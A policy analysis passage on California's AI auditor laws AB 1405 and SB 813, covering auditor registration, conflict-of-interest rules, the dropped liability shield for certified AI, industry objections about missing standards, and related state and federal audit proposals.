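AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The final text, on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must submit a description of their methods and the basis for any claims they make about their accuracy. The state will publish these submissions, excluding trade secrets, with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

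The conflict rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- An auditor can't have any financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable fee is allowed.
- It can't audit its own work, such as a control that it designed for the client. ForHumanity's similar ban runs out after a year, but this one has no time limit.
- It can't assign anyone who held an important role in the thing being audited during the past 12 months.
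- Nobody can look for a job with the client while working on its audit.

The rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients used to be stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an early version that banned an auditor from working for a client for 12 months after the audit ended. Under the final law, an auditor can apply for a job with the client within days of signing a favourable report. This matters a lot in a field where a few hundred people have the right skills and AI companies pay well.

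Each report must list what the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in access. This is useful because a client may otherwise present a narrow audit as a broad one, as HireVue did. But the auditor only has to give the report to the client, and California doesn't require anyone to publish it, so the people most likely to be misled may never see the list.

Anyone can report an auditor to the state, and auditors can't punish their employees for doing so or for going to the Attorney General or Labor Commissioner. The state can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants are exempt from the detailed rules on reports and conflicts if they follow their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

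The second law, SB 813, adds a higher status for auditors, that of "independent verification organization" (IVO). By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply for this status and on what grounds they can lose it. According to the final text on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an IVO must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the right measurements. The companies it assesses may pay it at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. Each IVO must report on its methods and funding every year.

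*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes what the bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, wanted: the government would set safety goals, and competing private organisations would verify that AI systems meet them. Fathom argues that verifiers should test the models themselves, much as engineers crash-test cars, instead of auditing a company's paperwork. The final law only partly reflects this. One draft defined a covered audit as a check on whether an AI system was safe, effective, reliable or secure enough to comply with state law. Lawmakers replaced that with a check on the company's internal controls, which is much closer to the paperwork audit Fathom opposed.

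### Should certification protect a company in court?

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. In March 2025 its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan that would have given certified AI companies almost complete protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would oversee the certifiers | Effect in a lawsuit |
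|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General | Certification defeats any claim except one for intentional misconduct |
| After an April 2025 hearing | The Attorney General | The court presumes that the developer took due care until it sees evidence to the contrary |
| June 2026 | A new state commission | No special effect |
| September 2026 (final) | The Government Operations Agency | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

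The main argument for protection is that companies will want something in return for joining a voluntary scheme, since an audit costs money and may turn up embarrassing problems. Fathom describes the benefit as a trusted signal and "legal clarity". A group of academics and other AI experts who supported the 2025 bill also argued that technology changes too fast for ordinary regulators, and that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining accountable to the government. ForHumanity's experience gives some support to the main argument. It offered certificates without any legal benefit, and there is little sign that AI companies wanted them.

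The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) gives the case against shielding certified AI from liability. In its example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and uses the software anyway, and one of the cars kills a pedestrian. Under the March 2025 text, the pedestrian's family couldn't have recovered anything from the company or the developer. Companies using certified software would also have had a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might make the harm look intentional.

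The company in the earlier example would have saved $1.8 million in expected damages by fixing its defect, so it would have paid for a fix that cost $1 million. If certification blocked every lawsuit, the fix would save it nothing in damages, and it would have little reason to repair a defect the certifier had missed, beyond protecting its reputation and keeping its certificate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, and it noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier.

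The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company met a good industry standard. A developer that had passed a rigorous audit could cite the audit in its defence, and the other side could reply that it was weak or out of date. The final wording gives the group almost exactly this, so an audit now counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case.

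Removing the legal protection from SB 813 seems right, because audits of AI systems still miss many serious flaws, and liability gives companies a reason to keep looking for them. However, the law now has little to attract developers. Customers or government buyers might start to insist on an IVO's approval, but the law doesn't require them to. If the scheme fails for lack of interest, requiring audits, as Illinois does, would be a better remedy than restoring the protection.

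### Do standards have to come first?

Business groups' main objection to the California bills was that the auditing field wasn't ready. In a joint letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, the trade association TechNet and two others called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. They wanted recognised credentials for auditors, legal consequences for negligence, and clear standards that companies, courts and the public could rely on.

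In 2025, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered a similar letter from the Business Software Alliance. They said that New York's hiring law had already led to several new auditing firms and that demand would create more. That is true but incomplete, because some of those firms produced very poor audits.

The two bills were meant to supply what the business groups said was missing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists audit requirements that were dropped from earlier California bills, including the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, and suggests they were dropped mainly because there was no framework for auditors. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported SB 813 because an expert commission could update standards faster than lawmakers could rewrite a statute.

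The Chamber then objected to the commission too, arguing that seven people couldn't know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards bodies draw on thousands of experts. It also asked whether the commission's standards would be advisory or binding, and whether the public could comment on them or challenge them in court. TechNet worried about conflicting state rules, pointing to similar plans in Ohio and Connecticut.

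These are reasonable points about the commission's design. But the Chamber opposed audits because there are no standards, then opposed the body that would write them, which in practice means asking for a long delay. Lawmakers dropped the commission from the final bill, so the Chamber's objection has helped to prolong the lack of standards it complained about. The agency will now consider existing standards and consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It will decide who is fit to be an IVO, but it doesn't have to decide how safe an AI system should be.

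The objection is weaker against the Illinois law, because the company's own framework supplies most of the criteria. Accountants also have long-standing rules for gathering and documenting evidence that work for many subjects. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which can offer substantial guidance on checking whether a company ran a test it had promised, but much less on judging whether a model is safe to release.

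Any law that required auditors to answer that harder question would need more preparation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, makes this point about OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which includes third-party audits. It says the obligations OpenAI lists would have to be met in sequence, because the most important ones depend on earlier steps that OpenAI doesn't mention.

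Illinois needs its first auditors in 2028, a year before California's register opens, and the register covers only audits related to Californian law. No state will therefore have checked the qualifications of the first companies to audit a frontier developer under a legal mandate, unless those companies have become IVOs by then.

### Other proposals

Virginia is studying whether to license auditors. The Transparency Coalition, which supports audits and advised lawmakers on several of these bills, reports that a 2026 law, HB 797, requires the state's technology commission to recommend a licensing system. Virginia's legislature could consider a bill in early 2027.

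In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would require large developers to hire a federally licensed IVO every six months. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these auditors would have access to staff and unredacted records, and would judge whether the developer's framework was adequate, which Illinois auditors don't have to do. They would report to a federal centre that could discipline them or refer a developer to the Attorney General.

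The proposals differ most on who could stop a dangerous release. According to Fathom, the Great American AI Act would let attorneys general ask a court to intervene. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block a model after a bad outside assessment, while OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role. *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the centrist think tank Third Way, favours vetting before release by either the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation or independent verification organisations (IVOs).

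The FRONTIER Act would also rely on licensed private verifiers. A supporter argued in Fortune (2026) that the act would create a new profession outside the AI companies and give insurers the independent evidence they need to price catastrophic risks.

California may also go further. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that the state wanted mandatory audits. AB 1, a bill for the legislative session that opens on December 7, 2026, would have the state assign evaluators to developers and require developers to assess a model's risks before using it internally. The state would have to find enough qualified evaluators and decide who pays them.
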